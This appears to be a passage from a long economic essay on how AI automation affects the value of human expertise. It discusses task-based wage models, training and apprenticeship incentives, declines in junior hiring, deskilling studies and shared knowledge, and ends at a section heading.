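Work that a person has done without AI could become the new scarce good. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants rated the same ChatGPT advice as more effective, better and more authentic when they thought another online worker had written it. But these ratings don't show that people would buy human work, and those who think human advice works better may want it for that reason rather than because it is rare.

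The coffee-maker experiments come closer to measuring a price. In the version with bonuses of up to $5, writers without the AI label got about 43% more, and the difference remained after Kim and colleagues allowed for how effective other people thought each post was. But the managers were rewarding a worker with someone else's money, not choosing between two products in a shop. The comparison group in that version also heard nothing about AI, so the result may be a discount for AI work rather than a premium for human work.

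If people prefer human work because it is scarce, that preference should grow as AI work becomes more common. A single experiment can't test this, and a dislike of AI would produce the same preference without any change over time. The evidence that people prefer human work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they came to value it more because everything else became abundant.

A premium would also be hard to collect, because anyone can claim to have worked without AI. Participants in Niszczota and Grützner's study destroyed more of a person's bonus when that person only claimed not to have used AI than when there was a record to prove it. Buyers this suspicious may pay extra only for work they can watch being done, such as a live performance, or for work by someone they already trust. An unknown illustrator who draws everything by hand may then earn no more than one who uses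 AI.

### What mathematicians admire

Mathematicians have argued openly about this kind of shift. Solving famous problems used to bring the highest status, but AI systems can now solve many of them. The Fields medallists' protest of September 2026 and Sanderson's call to reward good explanations would both shift esteem from finding answers towards making sense of them. Gowers resisted this because some mathematicians do mathematics in order to solve problems.

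András Juhász defends fast discovery because the public gains from having an answer early. That benefit doesn't determine whether to admire the person who typed the request. Mathematicians can welcome an AI proof without ranking its owner above someone who spent ten years building the theory behind it.

Guo has proposed a more drastic rule of valuing only what AI can't reproduce. Suppose a paper deserves 30 points for asking a good question, 50 for the proof and 20 for the explanation. Once a model can produce the proof, the author keeps 50 points. When a later model can also write the explanation, the author keeps 30, though the paper hasn't changed. The rule helps mathematicians decide what to learn next, since there is little reason to spend years practising something a machine does easily. But it is a bad measure of past achievement, because people don't think less of Newton now that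 AI can reproduce calculus.

The rule would also be hard to apply fairly. A model that has read a paper can repeat its argument, so the test would need a model that had never seen the paper. And a result may look easy only because somebody has already worked out how to state it and shown that it is possible.

### Are new standards self-serving?

A sceptic will point out that experts tend to start emphasising explanation, taste or judgment just as machines overtake them at another skill. Those who already have jobs and medals also have the most influence over what their field values next. On this view, the new standard protects their status, and they will replace it as soon as AI meets it.

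The medallists of 2026 have a partial defence in the history of mathematics. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people to understand mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Gowers complained that mathematicians held theory building in higher regard than problem solving. Neither could have been reacting to machines that solved famous problems. The medallists of 2026 had also won the highest prize under the old standard, so they had less to gain from a new one than a young mathematician whom an AI system has just beaten to a result.

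An argument can also be right even if it benefits the person making it. If a proof that nobody understands is less useful than one that people can build on, then mathematicians should reward those who explain proofs, even if the people arguing for this would benefit. A better test of their motives will come when AI also writes the clearest explanations. If they then look for another skill to admire instead of welcoming those explanations, that would suggest they valued explaining for its status rather than its help to readers.

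## Does automation make the expertise that remains worth more or less?

When AI takes over part of a job, the worker's pay comes to depend on what is left. Expertise commands a high price only while it is both useful and scarce, and automation can affect either. American accounting clerks and stock clerks show how differently this can turn out. In 1980 both did a lot of routine paperwork that computers would later take over. Autor and Thompson estimated what had happened to the two jobs by 2018, with pay adjusted for inflation:

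| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over many of the easier parts of an accounting clerk's work, such as recording transactions, and left more of the problem-solving. It took over some of the hardest parts of a stock clerk's work, such as working out prices and checking goods against specifications. That left counting, weighing and shelving, which most adults can learn quickly. Someone who only counted the tasks a computer could do would have expected the two jobs to fare about the same.

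### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Autor and Thompson treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and one person has to do all those that a machine doesn't. Most professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. In their model, a worker can do only tasks that need no more expertise than they have, so the remaining task that needs the most expertise determines who can do the job.

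Suppose ten workers have expertise levels from 1 to 10. The accounting clerk's job combines bookkeeping at level 3 with problem-solving at level 6, so the five workers at levels 6 to 10 can do it. The stock clerk's job combines pricing at level 3 with shelving, which anyone can do, so eight workers qualify. Software then takes over every task up to level 3. Now all ten workers can be stock clerks, and the job's pay falls to that of other jobs anyone can do. The workers at levels 1 and 2 may gain, but those whose skill at pricing used to set them apart lose.

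Suppose an accounting clerk used to spend half the day on bookkeeping and the other half solving four problems at $40 each, earning $160. Software that does the bookkeeping for $2 per problem lets the clerk spend all day on problems and solve eight. If the extra supply lowers the price to $30, the clerk earns $224 after paying for the software. If it lowers the price to $20, the clerk earns $144, less than before. The model's prediction that removing easy tasks raises pay therefore depends on its assumption that customers buy enough more at lower prices for productive workers to come out ahead.

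In Autor and Thompson's formal model, removing easy tasks from a job doesn't reduce the number of people who qualify for it. The same five workers qualify as accounting clerks before and after, and their number falls only relative to the number who qualify for the jobs that everyone can now enter. In their data, however, Autor and Thompson measure the average level of a job's tasks instead of the highest, and they expect fewer people to qualify as the average rises. This idea is looser but reasonable. A firm might once have hired a careful bookkeeper who was poor at solving problems, but it has little use for that person when the job is all problem-solving.

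### Measuring expertise by the rarity of words

To test this on real jobs, Autor and Thompson used the wording of task descriptions to measure how much expertise each task requires. Specialists invent words for things they often discuss and other people rarely do, so a description full of such words probably describes expert work.

Their starting point was an index of how common English words are:

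index = 10 × (log₁₀ U + 4)

where U is how often a word appears, adjusted for how widely its use is spread across subjects. "Color" scores 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, which makes "luminance" roughly a thousand times rarer. The adjustment matters because some rare words aren't specialised. "Elasticity" nearly always turns up in economics, but "pernicious" could appear in a novel, a newspaper or a medical textbook. The index also makes an unusual but simple word like "mop" look expert, so the researchers corrected it with a list of 3,000 words that American nine- and ten-year-olds know. They then reversed the scale, so that a higher score meant more expertise, and averaged the words in each task and the tasks in each job.

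The descriptions came from government guides to occupations published in 1977 and 2018. The guides word the same task differently, so the researchers used a language model to match tasks by meaning. Any task without a close match counted as removed or added. File clerks, for instance, had stopped punching data onto cards and begun entering it into computer systems.

The scores predict pay quite well. An occupation one standard deviation above another in expertise paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018, and part of the difference remained after the researchers accounted for education. But some individual scores look wrong. Dental assistants scored well above computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much. Executives scored too low because their guides described the work in everyday phrases like "improve efficiency". Such errors matter less when comparing the same occupation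 in two different years, as Autor and Thompson did to test their main predictions.

### What happened to pay and employment

Between 1980 and 2018, the data from 303 occupations followed the predicted pattern. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations in a job's expertise over a decade went with about 1.8% higher pay and 5% fewer workers, compared with other occupations. That is a large rise, since the average for all American workers rose by less than 0.01 a decade. The number of tasks had a separate effect. A job whose number of tasks grew by 10%, with no change in expertise, had about 3% higher pay and 14% more workers. Losing hard tasks can therefore reduce the number of workers in a job because there is less to do, but also increase it because more people can do the work that remains.

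To reduce the risk that something else had changed both the tasks and the pay, Autor and Thompson calculated how each job's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it contained in 1977. Routine tasks made up about two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared by 2018 and only a sixth of the tasks that people took on. Relative pay fell in jobs whose routine tasks had been the harder ones and rose where they had been the easier ones. This is the best evidence that the kind of task a machine removes affects pay.

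The equivalent test for employment worked only after the researchers left out four occupations where employment had collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. They also had to leave out typists, bank tellers and postal carriers, because every task in those jobs counted as routine, which left nothing to measure. The framework is therefore much more useful for jobs that lose some of their tasks than for jobs that lose nearly all of them.

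Higher average pay in a job also doesn't mean that everyone who used to do it is better off. Some of the increase may have come from less skilled workers leaving rather than from raises for those who stayed, and the data can't separate the two. Multiplying the number of jobs by hourly pay suggests that accounting clerks as a group earned slightly less in 2018 than in 1980, while stock clerks earned more than twice what they had in 1980.

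The data end before generative AI, so they may not be a good guide to its effects. About 77% of the tasks that people took on between 1977 and 2018 involved abstract work, such as analysis or decisions, which computers couldn't do at the time but much of which AI can now do. The model also assumes that machines take over easier tasks before harder ones, but AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics while people still do plenty of simpler work.

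### When one weak task spoils the result

Automation can also help experts by giving them more time for their remaining tasks. This matters in jobs where doing one task badly lowers the value of all the others. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives two examples: a drummer who is mostly on the beat isn't good enough, and neither is a cook who follows most of the recipe.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models jobs in which the quality of the whole is the qualities of the individual tasks multiplied together. The name refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker's time is fixed, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can give more attention to the others.

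Suppose a lawyer has three hours for a case and has to read documents, talk to the client and plan a strategy. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the quality of the whole case is the three multiplied together. An hour on each gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If an AI system reads the documents with a quality of 0.8, the lawyer can spend an hour and a half on each of the other tasks, and the result rises to 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.8, even though the AI reads less well than the lawyer did. If the AI could also talk to the client with a quality of 0.8, the lawyer could spend all three hours on strategy, but the result would rise only slightly, to 0.8 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.92. So the gain from automating one task depends on which others are already automated. A forecast that simply adds up the tasks AI can do ignores this. Gans and Goldfarb argue that when tasks depend on one another, such a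 forecast will overstate how many workers lose out.

In this model, labour income can rise when a machine does part of the job, because the remaining human tasks limit the quality of the whole. The lawyer could gain even if the machine took the hardest task, as long as the case still depended on the lawyer's attention to the other tasks. In Autor and Thompson's model, the lawyer's pay would fall in that case, because less expert lawyers could enter. Both effects could occur at once, so whether the lawyer gains overall would depend on how many competitors entered.

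Demand matters here too. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the remaining work might expand to fill the day, or there might be less work and fewer lawyers to do it. If lawyers spend a tenth as long on each case, they would need ten times as many cases to keep them all busy. They could stay busy with fewer than that if they gave each case more attention and clients would pay for the improvement.

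Employers can also redesign the job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) describes a radiologist who reads scans and advises other doctors. If AI reads the scans, the hospital could have the radiologist supervise the AI as well as advise doctors, or give the supervision to a specialist. In the first case the radiologist needs broader skills, and in the second, skill at reading scans may no longer earn anything. In the paper, pay depends on the most expert task left in a job. A senior job can survive the change while the junior job built around the automated task disappears.

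Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give another reason why a list of tasks is a poor guide. In their model, AI can carry out several consecutive steps as a chain, and firms weigh the benefits of specialised workers against the cost of coordinating them. A person may therefore lose a task they do better than the AI. For example, if AI drafts and formats a report, a firm might also let it check the figures in between, even though a person would check them better, because passing the draft to a person and back would take more time than the better check is worth.

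### Experts who solve what others can't

The models described so far mostly look at one job at a time, but experts often earn their living by helping less expert people. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, studied firms where workers do routine work and take the problems they can't solve to an expert. Each person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems they can solve alone. If answering a question takes the expert an amount of time h, the number of workers one expert can support is

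n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

When h is one half and workers can solve 60% of their problems themselves, one expert can support five workers. Workers who know more ask fewer questions, so the expert can support more of them.

The economic model represents AI as any number of software agents with the same knowledge, since a firm can run many copies of one AI system. *Autonomous* agents can do routine work and answer questions, while *advice-only* agents can only answer questions. The table shows what the equations imply for pay if knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, h is one half and computing power is plentiful. A wage of 1 is the value of one solved problem.

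| Person's knowledge | No AI | Autonomous AI with knowledge 0.425 | Autonomous AI with knowledge 0.85 | Advice-only AI with knowledge 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

A basic autonomous AI hurts beginners because it competes for their work and because the best experts switch from supervising them to supervising AI. A more advanced one gives beginners cheap help, so they gain a little, but it hurts experts who know only as much as it does, because firms can rent the AI instead. The most knowledgeable experts gain from either kind, because AI does the routine work and only they can solve the hardest problems.

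If the advanced AI can only give advice, beginners do far better, because advice becomes almost free and the AI can't do their jobs on its own. The top expert, who used to sell advice, earns less than before AI. The economy also produces less, because computing power that could have done routine work goes unused. A rule that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore help beginners but reduce total output.

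These results assume that there is always more work than people and AI can handle, and that some problems remain too hard for AI. Ide and Talamàs also looked at what happens without these assumptions. If AI can solve every problem, even the top experts are worse off. If there is enough computing power to do all the available work, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

### What early studies of generative AI found

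The difference between advice and autonomous work helps explain why early studies of generative AI seemed to disagree. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a large American company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant to help them during conversations with customers. Ide and Talamàs report that the less skilled staff became significantly more productive, while the productivity of experienced staff hardly changed. They also cite an experiment in which people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. AI help was again more useful to those who were worse at the task.

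After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers advertised fewer white-collar jobs that needed little knowledge, such as entry-level office work, and more that needed a lot, such as executive positions. Ide and Talamàs take this as a sign that firms saw AI as a basic co-worker, which would replace beginners and make experts more valuable. Other things also changed in those years, so ChatGPT may not be the whole reason.

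Neither kind of study shows what happened to experts' pay. A support worker who answers more questions an hour may get a raise, or the company may keep the gain and hire fewer people. A job advertisement shows that an employer wants to hire someone, but not how much that person will earn.

The productivity studies also tested AI that helped people do customer-service work, but the payments company Klarna used OpenAI's models to automate more than 700 roles in that occupation. The beginners who gain most from an assistant may therefore have the jobs that an autonomous system can most easily take. By 2026 agents were also doing expert work. OpenAI's agents produced their Navier–Stokes proof in less than four days, although experts still had to work out what was new in it. The early findings are therefore a poor guide to how present systems affect the gap between beginners and experts.

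### How a better tool can reverse the effect

Even a tool that never works alone can first narrow this gap and then widen it. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), a worker has two tasks and uses the tool for one of them whenever it is better than they are. Output is

Y = (½(max(L₁, A)^ρ + L₂^ρ))^(1/ρ)

where L₁ and L₂ are the worker's abilities at the two tasks and A is the tool's ability at the first. The number ρ describes how well strength in one task makes up for weakness in the other. When ρ is very low, it doesn't help at all, and output is simply the lower of the two abilities.

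Suppose a report is only as good as the weaker of its writer's two skills, writing and research. Without AI, a beginner who writes at level 2 and researches at level 3 produces a level 2 report, and an expert who writes at level 4 and researches at level 8 produces a level 4 report. A tool that writes at level 3 raises the beginner's report to level 3 and doesn't help the expert, so the gap narrows from 2 levels to 1. A tool that writes at level 10 still leaves the beginner at level 3 because of weak research, but it raises the expert to level 8, so the gap widens to 5. A study would therefore find that AI reduces inequality or increases it depending on which tool it tested.

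This finding is about output rather than pay, and the reversal depends on skill at one task not easily making up for weakness at the other. If strong writing could fully make up for weak research, the better tool would have narrowed the gap further.

### When computing power sets the wage

All these ways for experts to gain depend on some valuable task that AI can't do. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise this definition because it allows a rigorous discussion of AGI's effects.

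Restrepo calls work *bottleneck* if growth would slow without it and *supplementary* if it would not. As computing power expands, AI takes over all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work that AI could do, because the computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as suggesting that, for this reason, much of today's work "may never be automated".

In such an economy, pay for a job moves towards the value that the computing power needed to do it could produce elsewhere. If the chips needed to do an hour of a translator's work could produce $8 of value elsewhere, the translator's hour is worth about $8. The wage depends on how scarce chips are, not on how many years the translator spent learning the language or how few people speak it.

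Restrepo also finds that workers' share of national income falls towards zero. That share can fall without wages falling. If workers earn 60 out of a total of 100, and the total grows to 10,000 while their earnings stay at 60, their share drops from 60% to 0.6% but they can still buy as much as before. However, almost all the gains go to whoever owns the computing power. Experts also lose their advantage over other workers unless their work would take more computing power to reproduce.

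Workers may get little warning before their pay starts to fall. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) simulates an economy with ten times as much capital as labour, in which the two are strong complements. Wages rise at an increasing rate until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then shortly afterwards drop by about 85%. They rise at first because production is limited by the tasks that only people can do, so each advance in automation makes human work more valuable. They fall once labour is no longer the limit. The exact threshold depends on the simulation's assumptions, but the example shows why rising pay for experts is weak evidence that further automation will also raise it.

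Workers' total income won't necessarily collapse, even if people are left with very few tasks. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the outcome depends on whether the value of the remaining work grows faster than the amount of it shrinks. If the share of tasks that need people falls from 10% to 1% and earnings per task rise 20-fold, workers' total income doubles. If earnings per task rise only fivefold, it halves. Restrepo's case differs because AI can do all the essential tasks, so there is no human bottleneck whose value could keep rising.

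### Could AI let more people do expert work?

Autor hopes that AI will help rebuild the middle class by letting people with less training do work that only highly paid experts do now. A nurse with a good AI system might make some decisions that currently have to wait for a doctor. More patients would get care and the nurse could earn more.

This would help nurses partly by making doctors' expertise less scarce. Suppose doctors earn $100 an hour and nurses $40, and AI lets enough nurses do part of the doctors' work that it pays everyone $70 an hour. For that work, nurses gain $30 an hour, doctors lose $30, and patients pay less. Many people would consider that an improvement, but doctors would have reason to resist it. This outcome also fits Autor and Thompson's finding that jobs tend to pay less and employ more people when they lose their hardest tasks.

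A more serious objection is that a system good enough to guide a beginner through expert work may soon do the work itself. In Ide and Talamàs' model, a beginner earns 0.85 when the advanced AI can only advise, and half as much when it can also work alone. That is still slightly more than the 0.36 they earned before AI, so beginners needn't end up worse off than they started. But they are worse off if AI can handle all the work there is, because then they have no job. The objection is therefore strongest in fields where computing power grows faster than demand.

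Beginners may also lose bargaining power before AI can fully replace them. Gans points out that better automation can raise the value of a worker's contribution while giving the firm a better alternative to that worker. A firm that could plausibly automate the whole job next year has less reason to offer a raise this year, even to someone who has become much more productive.

Autor's hope looks most realistic where the work needs something besides knowledge. The nurse has to examine the patient, which current AI systems can't do. A lawyer's AI tool can review contracts but can't argue a case in court. Someone also has to be responsible for mistakes, and the law may require that person to have a licence. These requirements protect less expert workers only if the rules let them do the task, so a licence that only doctors can hold would protect doctors instead.

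The hope is weaker for work that people do entirely on a screen and customers can easily check, such as writing a simple program. A beginner with an AI system may be able to do that work for a while, but customers can soon ask the system themselves. Training for such a job could therefore lose money. If a course costs $40,000 and raises pay by $10,000 a year, it takes four years to recoup the cost. Someone whose new skill is valuable for only three years ends up $10,000 worse off, even though AI did help them do expert work.

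## How do people become experts when AI does beginners' work?

Much of what experts know is tacit, so beginners can't get it from a book or a course. Young lawyers, programmers and chefs pick it up on the job, by doing simple work for people who know more. They usually earn less than their work is worth, and in effect the difference pays for their training. If AI does the simple work, beginners have much less to offer in exchange for training.

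### Why beginners pay with work

Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that novices can't afford to buy their training and can't simply promise to pay for it later. An earlier Kellogg Insight article gives the example of a famous chef who might want $5 million to close the restaurant and train one person. The chef could let the novice pay later, but couldn't take the knowledge back if the novice left without paying.

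The economist Gary Becker identified a related problem for employers. A firm that teaches general skills may lose the employee to a rival that paid nothing for the training. Junior work avoids this problem because the firm recovers the cost while the employee is still learning. In *The AI Becker problem*, a post on Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano says that a law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. AI tools can now review contracts in minutes.

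### When training still pays

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) modelled how AI changes this bargain. With AI, a junior has to know more before adding anything to what AI can do alone, but fully trained people may also become more productive. The outcome depends on the *expertise leverage ratio*, which they define in the paper's current version as the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable for the senior as it was before AI.

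A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior with knowledge x produces x a year, teaching takes no effort, and the junior earns nothing until the training ends. Money a year from now is worth less than money today, at a rate r. The junior can leave at any time and earn x a year for ever, or wait t more years and then earn X, the output of a fully trained person. To keep the junior from leaving, the senior has to teach just fast enough that

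x = X e^(−rt)

The junior's output then grows at the same rate at which the senior discounts it, so each year of training is worth the same in today's money. If the training lasts T years, the senior earns

T X e^(−rT)

A longer training gives the senior more years of free work, but the junior has to start from a lower level. The best length for the senior is 1/r, which is ten years when r is 10%. The junior then starts at X/e, or about 37% of full output. AI does no harm if it can't do that much by itself. If it can do more, the senior has to bring the junior above AI's level at once, and has less knowledge left to trade for work. With outputs in thousands of dollars a year, the formula gives:

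| Output of AI alone | Output of a fully trained person | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 10 years | 368 |
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 10 years | 368 |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 6.9 years | 347 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 2.2 years | 179 |
| 50 | 200 | 4 | 10 years | 736 |
| 80 | 160 | 2 | 6.9 years | 555 |

If recruiting and supervising a junior costs the firm 200, it stops training anyone in the fourth case. In the fifth, AI has doubled what a trained person can do, and training is worth twice as much as before. The last case is also better than having no AI, although its ratio is only 2. A ratio above e therefore guarantees that training remains worthwhile, but training can still be worthwhile when the ratio is lower.

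These numbers are only an illustration, since real juniors get paid and a partner's time is expensive, but some possible remedies follow from them. Rayo proposes that juniors could accept lower pay for longer after their training, that governments could offer grants or loans, or that universities could bring students above AI's level before they start work. Singapore's government already refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide eligible certified training, according to Silicon Continent. All of these move the cost to either the junior or the taxpayer.

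Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies how technology changes which novices learn from which experts. If AI led the best lawyers to take on fewer juniors, the next generation of lawyers could learn less even if the total number of trainees stayed the same.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left young people's employment in the exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap had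 been 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell mostly because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers in these occupations were leaving or losing their jobs less often than before, and base pay hardly changed. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it for help with tasks.

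In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compared firms instead of occupations. The May 2026 version used the online CVs of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, as 10,433 had by March 2025. From 2015 until the end of 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It then began to fall behind at adopters, and the gap reached about 9% after six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in its trend.

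The gap was about the same when Hosseini and Lichtinger compared juniors with seniors at the same firm, so a shock that hit everyone in the firm equally can't explain it. Slower hiring again accounted for most of the decline. After 2023, adopters' advertisements for junior jobs also became less likely to mention the tasks most exposed to AI. This is closer to direct evidence that AI is taking beginners' work, though firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways. The study misses firms whose staff use chatbots without an official plan.

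### How much of the decline is due to AI?

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–19 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average.

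The size of such a shortfall depends on which years are used to set the trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the faster growth of 2015–19 in a group of office-based sectors and finds about twice as many jobs missing. Comparing employment with a trend also can't show why the jobs are missing. The November report mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes besides AI.

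Interest rates started rising in March 2022, only months before ChatGPT came out, so the timing fits both explanations. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this sensitivity, their estimate for young workers hardly changed. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior employment at firms adopting AI responds differently to changes in interest rates.

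Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more of the decline. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom. The remaining 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level, and the fall continued long after the boom ended.

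The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI. Occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, and allowing for this cuts the estimated decline in the most exposed occupations from 18% to 9%. The lower figure is right if something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic, but it is too low if AI mainly replaces the codified knowledge that universities teach. Remote work may matter too, because it makes beginners harder to train. Lambert and Schindler found that it accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues didn't find this in their payroll data.

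The payroll sample may also overstate the problem. In that sample, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In a large national survey, it fell only 2%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most on education, health and public administration.

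Some studies find no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of eleven exposed occupations. Total employment in exposed American jobs hasn't collapsed either, but beginners could still be heavily affected, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the American payroll sample.

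AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some office work, but it may not account for the whole 19% gap. The decline at adopting firms also began surprisingly early, since firms rarely automate much within a few months. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, some of the jobs could come back.

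### Learning with AI and without it

Beginners who do get hired may still learn less if AI helps them with everything. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. In mathematics lessons, some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints based on their teachers' notes but withheld the answers, and some with only their books. All the students then took an exam without help.

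| | Practice score, compared with books only | Exam score, compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that withheld answers | 127% higher | About the same |

Many students had simply asked the ordinary chatbot for the solution. The experiment is good evidence that practice with AI can make people look more skilled than they are, and that the design of the tool matters. But even the safer version didn't teach students more than their books had. The experiment covered a few lessons at one school, so it can't show what years of such practice would do.

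Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on 52 programmers, most of them junior, who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. They weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need to check an AI system's code. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it write everything, but they had chosen how to use it, so they may have been keener to learn from the start. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so nobody knows whether the others would have caught up within a week.

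Experts may lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

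The drop is worrying, but the study was observational. Different patients came in the two periods, and the doctors' workload may have changed. The study also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered with some practice, or whether beginners who train with the system from the start would ever reach 28.4%.

Some workplaces deliberately keep practice that machines have made unnecessary. American nuclear operators have to train regularly on simulators because emergencies are rare in automated plants. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), an interview study of software engineers, describes a team that gives newcomers small tasks without explaining how to solve them. The tasks get larger until the team asks newcomers to find a problem and try to solve it.

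*The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a similar policy, in which juniors work without help on some of the tasks that AI can't yet do. The firm accepts lower quality today in return for having experts later. Becker's problem applies too, because a competitor can hire those experts after the firm has put up with their early mistakes.

### Good advice and the shared stock of knowledge

People who work things out for themselves often leave something useful for others, such as an answer on a public forum. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this. A good decision needs general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for instance, needs to understand both medicine and the patient. In the model, people's effort to understand their own case also adds a little to general knowledge.

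When AI gives accurate advice about a particular case, people have less need to learn for themselves. They make better decisions today but add less to the stock of general knowledge. Effort to learn is worth more when there is more general knowledge to combine it with, so as the stock shrinks, people make less effort and contribute even less. If people readily give up the effort and the advice is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. More accurate advice makes people better off only up to a point, after which the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the gain.

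This result depends on the assumption that only human effort replenishes the stock of shared knowledge. Suppose the stock is 100 units and people normally replace the 10% that goes out of date each year. With AI advice, they add only 5% of the remaining stock, so it shrinks by 5% a year towards zero. But if AI also adds 3 units a year, the stock settles at 60, where those 3 units exactly offset the 5% loss. If AI adds 6 units a year, the stock settles at 120, which is more than people started with.

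AI systems can add to the public stock of knowledge, since they have solved open problems in mathematics and companies have published the proofs. A complete collapse of that stock therefore seems unlikely in fields where this happens. The worry is more serious where useful answers stay in private chats, or where knowledge comes from dealing with real patients and customers and nobody records it. Even a large public stock doesn't produce experts unless people turn the published proofs and manuals back into skill, and the experiments suggest that they do less of this when AI will give them the answer.

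### What the remaining experts could charge

Suppose a profession has 100,000 experts, of whom 3,000 retire each year. If firms train only 2,000 replacements a year, 90,000 experts are left after ten years. If clients want as much work as before, they'll compete for fewer people and fees will rise. But if AI has taken over a fifth of each expert's work, 80,000 experts can do what 100,000 used to do. That leaves 10,000 too many, so fees will fall even though the profession has shrunk.

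Firms cutting junior jobs today are in effect betting on the second outcome. If they are wrong, high fees should eventually bring training back. In Garicano and Rayo's model, if a shortage raises the value of a trained person's work from 100 to 150 while AI alone still produces 50, the ratio of the two rises from 2 to 3 and training becomes safe again. The shortage would still last for years, because new experts take that long to train.

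## What happened to the standing of experts when earlier technologies took over their work?

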